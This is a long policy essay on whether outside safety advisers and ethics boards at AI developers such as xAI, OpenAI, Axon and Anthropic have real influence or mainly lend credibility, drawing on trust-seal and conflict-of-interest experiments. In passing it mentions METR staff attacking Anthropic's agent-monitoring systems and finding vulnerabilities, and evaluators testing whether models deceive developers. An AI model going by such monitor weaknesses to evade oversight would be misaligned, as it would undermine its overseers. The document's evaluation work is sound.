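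OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the feature would produce only text, which she described as smut rather than pornography. She said the company's age prediction performed about as well as others in the industry but would never be foolproof. She added that OpenAI trains its models to remind users that they need real-world relationships, and that it had a plan to monitor the feature's long-term effects. Some employees defended the idea on principle, because companies had once used arguments like those against the feature to ban LGBT content. Altman had suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue.

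Before the January meeting, OpenAI had moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying that it was prioritising other products but still intended to release the feature. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company wanted to wait for long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and had also discussed dropping the project altogether. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in place, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

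One reading is that OpenAI ignored its advisers. They objected unanimously to its erotica plan, and it kept to the plan for weeks. When it changed course, it gave a commercial reason, which other evidence supports. Investors thought the project offered too little reward for its risks. HotNews.ro's *Versiunea „erotică" a ChatGPT a fost suspendată pe termen nedefinit la OpenAI* reports that, in the same week as the indefinite hold, OpenAI also announced that it was closing its video generator and scaling back a shopping feature. The company was turning its attention to business customers and programmers. On this reading, the erotica plan was one of several side projects that it cut.

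Alternatively, the advice may have helped to stop it. OpenAI said it was waiting for research on emotional attachment, one of the two dangers the council had stressed. The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the March delay. After that delay, but before OpenAI decided on the indefinite hold, the Journal published its account of the meeting, including the phrase "sexy suicide coach". The council's objection may have had more effect once it was reported than it had as private advice. If so, the result depended on unnamed people leaking details of the meeting to the Journal.

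OpenAI seems to have overridden the council in January, and the council's objections probably added to the pressure that later stopped the project. It is impossible to say how much, because OpenAI's own staff had independently identified compulsive use and emotional reliance as risks, and the faulty age checks might have delayed the launch anyway. If OpenAI improved its age checks and investors changed their minds, the main objection left would be the danger of emotional dependence among adults, and OpenAI's decision would then be better evidence of how much weight it gives to the council's view.

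### Two earlier councils, at Google and Axon

Companies had tried ethics councils before. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside members to consider hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year. Google said it would publish a summary of the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons from them, but the members would have had no power over Google's products.

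More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member of the council, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before any meeting had taken place, Google closed the council, saying that the council could not function as the company had wanted.

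Google's council collapsed before it had given the company any advice to ignore, so its collapse is poor evidence that such councils are for show, though it is sometimes treated as proof. It is better evidence about how companies choose advisers. Google picked the members itself and tried to include a range of political views, but many of its own staff didn't accept the council as a source of ethical guidance. Even if the council had survived, its members would have met only four times a year and had little chance of noticing a problem that Google didn't bring to them.

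Axon's board lasted much longer. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with experts on policing, law and technology. The board could publish its conclusions. Its first report, in 2019, advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The board succeeded here although it could only advise and police forces might well have bought the product.

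In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a plan to test Taser-equipped drones with a few police forces, and a majority voted against it. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan to put such drones in schools. The board had not reviewed that use, and when its members learned of the announcement shortly beforehand, they urged the company not to make it. Axon went ahead, and the board objected publicly.

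Within days, Axon paused the project, and nine board members, a majority, resigned. They said they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Smith replied that he had announced the idea to start a public discussion and that a working product was a long way off.

Axon's advisers had more freedom to speak than OpenAI's council seems to have, and they used it. Their public protest probably contributed to the pause, which followed quickly, but many other people were also criticizing the plan. The resignations also meant that the members who objected most strongly were no longer there to review the company's next product. Because an adviser can resign in protest only once, threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning.

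### A committee with the power to delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a different kind of body because its members are directors and it can delay a model's release. The board created it in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the superalignment team resigned, and Altman was initially a member. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a release until they had addressed its concerns.

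When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the committee would keep its power to require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's ordinary rules would allow the release. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. An adviser who wanted to stop a launch would have to persuade somebody with this kind of authority.

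There is no public record of the committee using its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation. She said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain is an employee, and she attributed the decision to the company. The committee may have demanded the decision, approved it or only heard about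 it.

A committee that never delays a release could be approving everything without scrutiny, or it could be so effective that managers fix or withdraw a model before the committee sees it. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second explanation quite well, but the staff may also have acted without considering the committee. Outsiders could better distinguish these cases if the committee published a yearly count of the releases it reviewed, the conditions it imposed and the delays it ordered. This count need not reveal anything about how a model works.

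Directors also depend on managers for information, as Toner's testimony about the launch of ChatGPT suggests. The duty to brief the committee before major releases is an improvement, but it covers only releases, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. A power to delay public release would not prevent harm that occurs before release unless the committee also reviews training and internal use.

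### Comparing the five cases

| | Who chose them; pay | What they could see | Could they speak publicly? | Could they stop anything? | What happened when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks at xAI, 2023–2026 | xAI; $1 a year, no equity | Knew that tests of Grok 4 had taken place; otherwise unknown | He did, in xAI's defence; limits unknown | No known power | No public disagreement with xAI |
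| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | OpenAI; pay unclear | Briefings from the company | Unclear; the objection became public through unnamed sources | No | OpenAI went ahead in January 2026, then shelved the plan in March |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google; pay unclear | Nothing, as it never met | Yes, in general terms | No | Google closed it after staff protests |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon; pay unclear | Products that Axon brought to it | Yes | No | Axon took its advice in 2019 and bypassed it in 2022; most members resigned |
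| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from 2024 | OpenAI's board, from its own directors | Safety evaluations for major releases | Its proceedings are confidential | Yes, it can delay or halt releases | No recorded use of the power |

The most powerful body in this small group says the least in public, and the one that spoke most freely had no power. A practical reason is that a company will more readily show sensitive test results to people who keep them secret, and its directors owe it a duty of confidence. But the public then has to judge the committee by its formal powers, without knowing how it has used them.

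These cases are also a biased sample, because people hear about advisers mainly when something goes wrong. Disputes lead to resignations and leaks. When an adviser suggests a change and an engineer makes it, there is usually nothing to report, and the company may prefer not to reveal that its first design was unsafe. Suppose advisers object to 40 plans and companies drop 20 of them. If the press reports half of the 20 failures but only one of the 20 successes, readers will see ten failures and one success. They would conclude that companies ignore their advisers about 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

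The bias runs in more than one direction. Companies like to publicise advice they have taken, as Axon did over facial recognition, and they can pick the cases that flatter them. Failures, like successes, can also go unrecorded, because some advisers say nothing when they are ignored. Estimating how often advice works requires following a set of advisers from their appointment and recording each recommendation before anyone knows whether the company will accept it. Companies could make this possible by agreeing at the outset to publish every formal recommendation and their reply after a fixed delay, with redactions for security.

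## Do advisers' names make people trust a company more?

The records of xAI, OpenAI, Google and Axon show what advisers could do inside a company, but not whether outsiders trusted the company more because of them. If outsiders did not, the advisers gave the company no unearned credibility, meaning trust beyond what the advisers' access and freedom to speak justify.

To test this directly, researchers would describe the same developer to two groups of people, mention a named adviser to only one group, and compare how much each group trusts the company. The closest experiments on AI tested seals, certificates and reassuring words attached to a product, rather than advisers or ethics boards. There are only a few of these experiments, and their results conflict.

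### Seals and labels on AI products

The clearest positive result comes from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Participants were shown descriptions of AI systems with or without a certification label, and a simple label increased both their trust in a system and their willingness to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. The labels made participants more willing to use a system mainly by making them believe it was competent and reliable, rather than by making them feel warmer towards it.

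The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly young adults in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. The researchers excluded another 38 people who failed an attention check by agreeing that they had never used a smartphone. A sample this size is large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but would usually miss a small one. The participants also judged written scenarios, so they had nothing to lose by trusting a bad system.

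*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which trust seals generally made no difference to how far people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The issuer's reputation may have caused this, but people who readily trust institutions may also readily trust AI. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

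Survey evidence is more favourable to labels. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease worries about privacy and data protection. According to de Almeida and colleagues, the participants preferred labels more strongly when the stakes were high. However, a stated preference is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because people may say they want a certificate and then ignore it.

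In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested words instead of seals. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios. The wording made no significant difference to those judgements, but people who had read "trustworthy" saw the AI as more benevolent and easier to use. A respected adviser's name might similarly make a company seem well-meaning without changing anyone's opinion of a particular product.

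Another possible explanation for the mixed results is that labels help some systems more than others. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment services, reviews earlier research and describes a "trust tipping point". Below a certain level of trustworthiness, a label can raise people's trust in a system, but above that level it adds nothing. If advisers' names work the same way, the developer with the worst reputation would gain the most from appointing an adviser, even though it may deserve that reputation.

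De Almeida and colleagues also found that participants who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If a famous adviser has the same effect, a developer that appointed one would make its rivals look worse and put pressure on them to find advisers too. The sellers in Celik and Strausz's model buy meaningless certificates under the same kind of pressure.

### Advice from people with something to gain

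In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether telling audiences what an adviser stands to gain protects them, and found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenters passed it to an estimator.

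In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups didn't know about the conflict of interest. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest in accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
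|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators moved only $2.47 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Their errors grew significantly, and they earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

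Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which he calls "moral licensing".

With the conflict disclosed, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were still further from the truth than without disclosure, because they varied more. Cain acknowledges that the students found it hard to correct the advice sensibly because they had a poor sense of the jars' value.

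Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time estimators had plenty of information, kept the same adviser for four rounds, and received the disclosure in the adviser's own handwriting. Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested an average of $236,137 when they kept their interest secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Disclosure now made estimators discount the advice significantly more, which tended to improve their accuracy. But Cain still concludes overall that audiences discount too little and that disclosure can leave them worse off.

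Cain also describes an unpublished experiment on how hard it is to ignore a suggested number. He and Moore asked 112 students for figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, even when the experimenters warned them that somebody had chosen the number to mislead them.

Later research qualifies these results. Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which advisers could avoid conflicts of interest. Mandatory disclosure then helped, because advisers turned down conflicts so that they would have nothing to disclose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They also found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggested that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete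 for clients.

Sah and Loewenstein's result may apply most closely to AI safety advice, because advisers to developers can often choose whether to have a financial interest. Hendrycks, for example, took only a token salary from xAI, which removes the financial motive that led advisers to exaggerate in the jar experiment. But neither experiment tested the effect of an adviser's wish to keep access to the company, or to believe that joining it was right.

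People may even trust unpaid advice too much. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. Similarly, a developer that announces its adviser's token salary may persuade people that the adviser is fully independent, without saying whether he can see test results or criticise the company.

The jar experiments apply fairly well to an adviser who makes a public claim, as Hendrycks did when he said that xAI had tested Grok 4, but poorly to a council member who says nothing in public. In that case, the audience has only a name and no advice to discount.

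### When people can check a claim against a rating

An independent rating gives people something to compare with a company's own account. *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter "Greenwashing"* (Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux, 2011) tested this on 122 French adults aged 25 to 45. All of them read a web page advertising the environmental commitments of an invented furniture retailer, whose claims were based on IKEA's use of wood from certified forests.

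Before reading the page, some participants saw a newspaper article about a non-profit that rated companies' environmental and social conduct. In the version one group saw, the retailer had always scored above 8 out of 10, and in the version another group saw, always below 2. A third group saw no article. Participants then rated the retailer on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Good rating | No rating | Poor rating |
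|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the brand | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Belief that it sincerely cared about the environment | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Belief that it wanted to improve its image | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

A poor rating lowered preference for the brand by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, while a good rating raised it by only about 0.4. People who saw no rating considered the retailer nearly as sincere as those who saw a good one did, so an unsupported claim worked well unless a poor rating contradicted it.

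The bottom row of the table shows that nearly everybody thought the company was promoting its green record to improve its image, whatever the rating. This belief had no measurable effect on how much they liked the brand. If the same is true of AI, critics will achieve little by pointing out that a developer appointed an adviser for publicity. Evidence that the developer's conduct falls short should hurt its reputation more.

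The experiment can't show whether the poor rating cancelled the benefit of the green claim, because every participant saw the claim. A company with a bad rating might have looked just as bad without making the claim. The researchers also used extreme scores and excluded participants who didn't notice that the retailer supported a cause.

The Future of Life Institute's grades could serve the same purpose for AI developers. A reader who saw xAI's F just before an announcement about its safety adviser would probably be less impressed by the announcement. But most customers won't see the grade and the announcement together, and some grades are less clear-cut than the ones in the experiment, such as Anthropic's C+, which both its supporters and its critics could cite.

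### The tobacco industry's scientific advisers

An advisory board can lend its name to a company for years, much longer than the hour or so that an experiment lasts. The American tobacco industry used advisory boards this way for decades, and lawsuits later made its internal documents public.

In December 1953, after research had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the heads of leading tobacco companies met in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They promised a research director of national standing and an advisory board of "scientists disinterested in the cigarette industry".

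The companies found people who fitted that description. The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. The board's members included Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who headed the Medical College of South Carolina; Paul Kotin, a cancer researcher at the University of Southern California; and Edwin B. Wilson, a Harvard statistician.

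Their main job was to award research grants. Much of the money went to reputable scientists who could publish what they found, so a board member could reasonably believe that he was using tobacco money to fund independent cancer research. Little's doubts about the case against cigarettes may have been sincere too, since he had long looked to heredity to explain cancer.

The industry's papers describe a different purpose. A Hill & Knowlton planning memo from when the committee was created stated: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it." In 1974 Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at the tobacco company Lorillard, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations, politics and litigation, rather than for specific scientific goals. In 1978 Robert Seligman of Philip Morris wrote that the companies had set up the committee as an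 industry "shield". The later memos are consistent with the first, but they are weaker evidence of what the founders intended because they date from twenty years or more afterwards.

Some people in the industry doubted the arrangement from early on. Liggett & Myers, a large cigarette company, had stayed out of the committee. In 1958 three visiting British tobacco scientists recorded the company's view that almost none of the projects the board supported dealt directly with smoking and lung cancer. From the 1960s industry lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the board's normal review. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had defrauded the public for decades, and that the committee and its successor had played a part in the fraud.

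The papers show that the industry expected respected names to help, but how much trust the board won is harder to show. Cigarette smoking per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose again until 1963, as one would expect if the reassurance worked. But addiction and the companies' promotion of filter cigarettes as a milder choice may also have contributed to the rise.

The tobacco case is relevant to AI because it shows that honest advisers doing real scientific work could still serve a purpose they had not chosen. It is not evidence of any AI developer's motives. The comparison is also limited because the tobacco board served a whole industry facing strong evidence that its product killed people, while the advisers at xAI and OpenAI each dealt with one company and with dangers that were partly still to come.

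### Investors, job applicants and legislators

Most of these experiments studied students or consumers, but a developer may care more about the opinions of investors, job applicants and legislators. These groups have more reason to check, and some are better able to. They may also be easier to impress, because they recognise the names. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals worked on people who trusted the issuer. Most Grok users have probably never heard of Dan Hendrycks, but a machine-learning graduate deciding whether to join xAI probably has. Consumer experiments could therefore underestimate an adviser's effect on specialists, unless specialists are also more likely to ask what access the adviser has.

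Michaely and Womack's work on conflicted stock analysts showed that having money at stake doesn't reliably make investors careful. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations were very important when choosing a financial adviser. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that formal verification is irrelevant to the trust people report "yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, asking investors how much they trust a developer could miss an effect on where they put their money.

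Job applicants can ask current and former employees what an adviser does, though this is harder for newcomers who don't know any. An applicant who misjudges a company could lose years of work, far more than a student loses by misjudging a jar of coins. The jar experiments are a poor guide to whether that larger risk would make people more careful.

Legislators can call an adviser to testify and ask what he has seen, which should make it easier to correct a false impression. But they have limited time and often rely on experts others already consider credible. Seligman noted in his memo that the tobacco committee's successor had supplied industry spokesmen for congressional hearings, so the companies saw value in presenting scientific authority to legislators.

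### A test of advisers' names

A better experiment would describe one fictional AI developer differently to each of four groups. The first would read about the company without an adviser. The second would read that a well-known safety researcher advises it, with no further details. The third would also read that the researcher gets quarterly briefings, is bound by a confidentiality agreement and cannot delay a release. The fourth would read that the same researcher can see all test results and publish criticism.

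If people who read only the adviser's name trusted the developer more than people who read about no adviser, the name would have raised trust. If the name-only group also trusted the developer more than people who knew about the quarterly briefings and the confidentiality agreement, that second difference would measure unearned credibility under those terms. The group that read about full access would show whether audiences reward a developer for giving an adviser real freedom.

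Researchers could also show half of each group a poor independent safety grade. Unlike the furniture experiment, this design would include people who saw the grade but no adviser, so it could show whether the grade cancels the benefit of the name. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five would require about 400 people per group, or 3,200 for all eight resulting groups.

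Researchers could recruit 3,200 consumers but not 3,200 legislators. They could instead ask fewer legislative staff to compare several fictional developers each, and give investors real money to divide between companies. To study job applicants, researchers could, with a developer's permission, randomly vary whether its job advertisements mention its safety adviser, then count the applicants for each version.

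## Should safety experts advise AI developers?

Nobody knows how much trust a developer gains by naming an adviser, so an expert invited to advise one has to guess. In July 2023, within days of xAI naming Dan Hendrycks as its adviser, people who work on AI safety, including Hendrycks himself, argued about his decision on LessWrong.

### The 2023 argument over xAI

The person who opened the discussion thought that the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, ought to look neutral because it had chosen a name that suggested it spoke for the field and had organised the widely reported statement on extinction. At the time, opponents were calling AI safety an agenda that suited the leading companies and distracted from harms AI was already causing. A tie to xAI would give policymakers a reason to suspect the centre's motives, even if it had no effect on Hendrycks's judgement.

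The critic also saw little sign that xAI's founders had thought hard about safety. Musk wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to spare humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without. The critic answered that even if people are more interesting than nothing, an AI might be able to make something more interesting from the same atoms. It was unclear whether Hendrycks had advised xAI on this plan.

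The critic's last point was that if xAI mainly wanted to look safe, help from an organisation that represented the field would make the safety-washing worse, because it would bring the company much more credit than help from an unknown adviser.

Hendrycks replied that without him xAI would probably have had no adviser. Another participant did not think this proved he had done a good deed, because that depended on whether his advice would substantially change xAI's direction, which nobody could yet tell.

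An invented example shows how much the advice would have to change. Suppose a company takes 20 risky decisions a year and gets 10% of them wrong, so it makes two serious mistakes. An adviser who prevents a quarter of the mistakes reduces the number to 1.5. But the adviser's name may also help the company to recruit staff and raise money, so that it builds more and takes more risky decisions. At 24 decisions a year it makes 1.8 mistakes, which is still better than having no adviser. At 28 it makes 2.1, which is worse. If the advice prevents a fraction f of the mistakes and the announcement increases the number of risky decisions by a fraction g, the two effects cancel out when:

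g = f ÷ (1 − f)

Growth of 33% wipes out the benefit of an adviser who prevents a quarter of the mistakes, and growth of just over 5% does the same for one who prevents only 5%. The example leaves out where the extra staff and money come from. If they would otherwise have gone to a more careless developer, the growth could be an improvement.

### What an adviser can do that a critic cannot

Outside critics usually learn about a danger after a company has released the product, when changing it is expensive and embarrassing. An adviser can raise the problem during design, and a manager can accept the advice without publicly admitting that the first plan was bad. Hendrycks gave a similar reason for joining xAI.

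People who defend taking safety jobs at AI companies argue that engineers may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about those risks. They add that an employee whom managers ignore can still leave a written record of the warning, which may matter later. And if the company's internal politics change, it would help to have people in place who have already thought about the dangers. An adviser who visits four times a year won't have much influence through daily contact with engineers, but can put a warning in writing as easily as an employee can.

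The work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives some evidence that access helps. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This suggests that outside review can improve a company's account of its risks, although a better report does not necessarily mean a safer model. Unlike most advisers, METR also had a defined task and published its results.

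A publicly named adviser can also threaten to leave. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that Hendrycks could cause some bad publicity for xAI by distancing himself from it, but that in the meantime xAI could answer worries about safety by pointing to him.

### What advising can cost

Some critics think that safety experts share a reputation, which any one of them can damage. One critic compared the field to the Catholic Church, where a scandal in one parish affects the others, and feared that Hendrycks's role would look like the whole field's endorsement of xAI. A defender doubted that Hendrycks was using up anything scarce, and saw no sign that other organisations had lost influence because of him. The critic conceded that the extinction statement had so far gained the field more goodwill than Hendrycks had lost it. If advising xAI did damage the field, legislators would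 listen less to other safety experts, but it would be very hard to trace that to one appointment.

A more familiar problem is that advisers may censor themselves to keep their access, and the company's staff may also become careful about what they tell advisers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi expects them to discourage staff from working with outsiders, which would leave even advisers who are free to speak with less information to share.

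Others worry that advisers make regulation seem less urgent. Some people who oppose taking safety jobs at AI companies say the companies use this work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. They would rather a company hired nobody than filled a ceremonial post, because the public could then see that it was going ahead without safeguards. Hendrycks takes the opposite view, that having an adviser is better than having none.

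His conduct is some evidence against the worry. He told Time that he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with competition between developers, and he helped draft California's SB 1047 while he was advising xAI. Advising the company did not stop him from seeking regulation, but it could still have made some legislators feel that xAI needed less regulation.

### Where the two sides disagree

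Much of the dispute is about whether companies act on advice. The public record of advisers at xAI, OpenAI and Axon is too limited to show how often companies do, so each side can assume the answer that supports its position. Someone deciding whether to advise a particular company can learn more by asking its former advisers and staff what happened to earlier recommendations.

The two sides also disagree about whether outsiders treat an adviser's role as approval. xAI's launch provides a little evidence. Fortune (2023) wrote that xAI's website hinted at Musk's concerns about AI because it named Hendrycks as an adviser. VentureBeat's headline about the appointment called xAI the fourth top research lab "focused on AI apocalypse". In the LessWrong discussion, one participant described xAI as safety-conscious, and the reason given when somebody asked was that Hendrycks advised it. Hendrycks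 had hardly had time to change anything at xAI, so these observers were drawing conclusions from his name. A few examples can't show how common this was, and thinking that a company worries about AI is different from thinking that it is careful.

The critic who opened the discussion asked Hendrycks whether he had considered advising xAI privately or referring the company to somebody else. Private advising avoids most of the downside, because a company can't gain public trust from an adviser the public doesn't know about. In the invented example, g would be zero and any useful advice would be an improvement. But a private adviser can't pressure the company by resigning publicly, and a leaked arrangement may look worse than one the company announced. A private adviser who also comments on the company in public would have to disclose the tie, or readers would mistake them for an independent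 critic.

An expert who suspects that a company only wants to use their name could offer to advise it without a public announcement. If the company then loses interest, that supports the suspicion, though the company might have an honest reason for wanting the arrangement to be public.

### Terms that would make an adviser's role informative

How much anyone should infer from a public advisory role depends on its terms. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. They give options for each question rather than recommending a single design. An individual adviser can ask most of the same questions before accepting a role.

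If an adviser's remit is published, the public can tell what the adviser's silence covers. If a company consults somebody only about the wording of its safety framework, their silence about a new model means nothing. The company should also guarantee the adviser access to information. For example, it could agree to show the adviser every test of dangerous capabilities at least two weeks before a release. Without that guarantee, it can brief the adviser regularly and still leave out the bad news.

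Advisers will usually have to keep some things confidential, such as details that would help an attacker. The agreement can list these narrowly and leave the adviser free to discuss everything else. It can also let the adviser say publicly that the company has withheld something, which does little harm to a company unless it has something awkward to explain. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, secured a right of this kind from OpenAI in November 2026, and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency".

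Hendrycks already met another condition at xAI by holding no equity. Holding no equity is the easiest of these terms to arrange, so by itself it is weaker evidence about the company than real access would be.

Written replies from developers to their advisers would help most with the dispute over whether advice changes anything. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and later published details of its recommendations and how OpenAI had followed them up. Other advisers could ask for the same. If OpenAI had been required to answer its well-being council in writing about the plan for erotic chats, the public might have learned the company's reasons without a leak.

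An adviser can also state in advance what would make them leave, which makes their silence stronger evidence that the company is careful. Suppose an adviser has a 60% chance of noticing that a company is careless, and the public thinks an adviser who noticed would speak out only 30% of the time. An observer who initially sees a 50% chance that the company is careful would raise that estimate to 55% if the adviser stayed silent. If a stated condition for leaving increased the 30% to 90%, the observer's estimate would rise to 68%.

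The best conditions for resigning depend on something the public cannot see. An adviser could promise to resign if the company refuses to show them test results before a release. As long as the adviser stayed, the public could infer that the company had shown them the results. A condition based on public events puts pressure on the company but gives the public no new information. For example, Hendrycks could have said that he would leave if xAI released a major model and published no test results within two weeks. xAI would have had more reason to publish on time, but anyone could already see in July 2025 that it had not done so for Grok 4. However, a fixed condition may force an adviser out just when they could do the most good. Promising to make a public statement instead of resigning would be less drastic.

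An adviser who cannot get such terms can at least tell the public not to assume them. METR staff did this after people began to think that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if anything worrying happened. One staff member explained that they did not want to safety-wash by accident.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let external evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

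While negotiating the terms, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-level access to a team from METR.

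The embedded team has six members, who have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

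METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are much better than any known terms of Hendrycks's role at xAI. They also let METR check from the inside whether a developer keeps its promises, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

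So far, only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has published the tiers, which helps because readers who saw only the phrase "independent evaluators" might assume that SecureBio had the same freedom as METR.

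### Who pays the evaluators and who can remove them

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it also said pooled or government funding would be better. Economists' work on certifiers supports that view. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, but this doesn't change Accenture's incentives.

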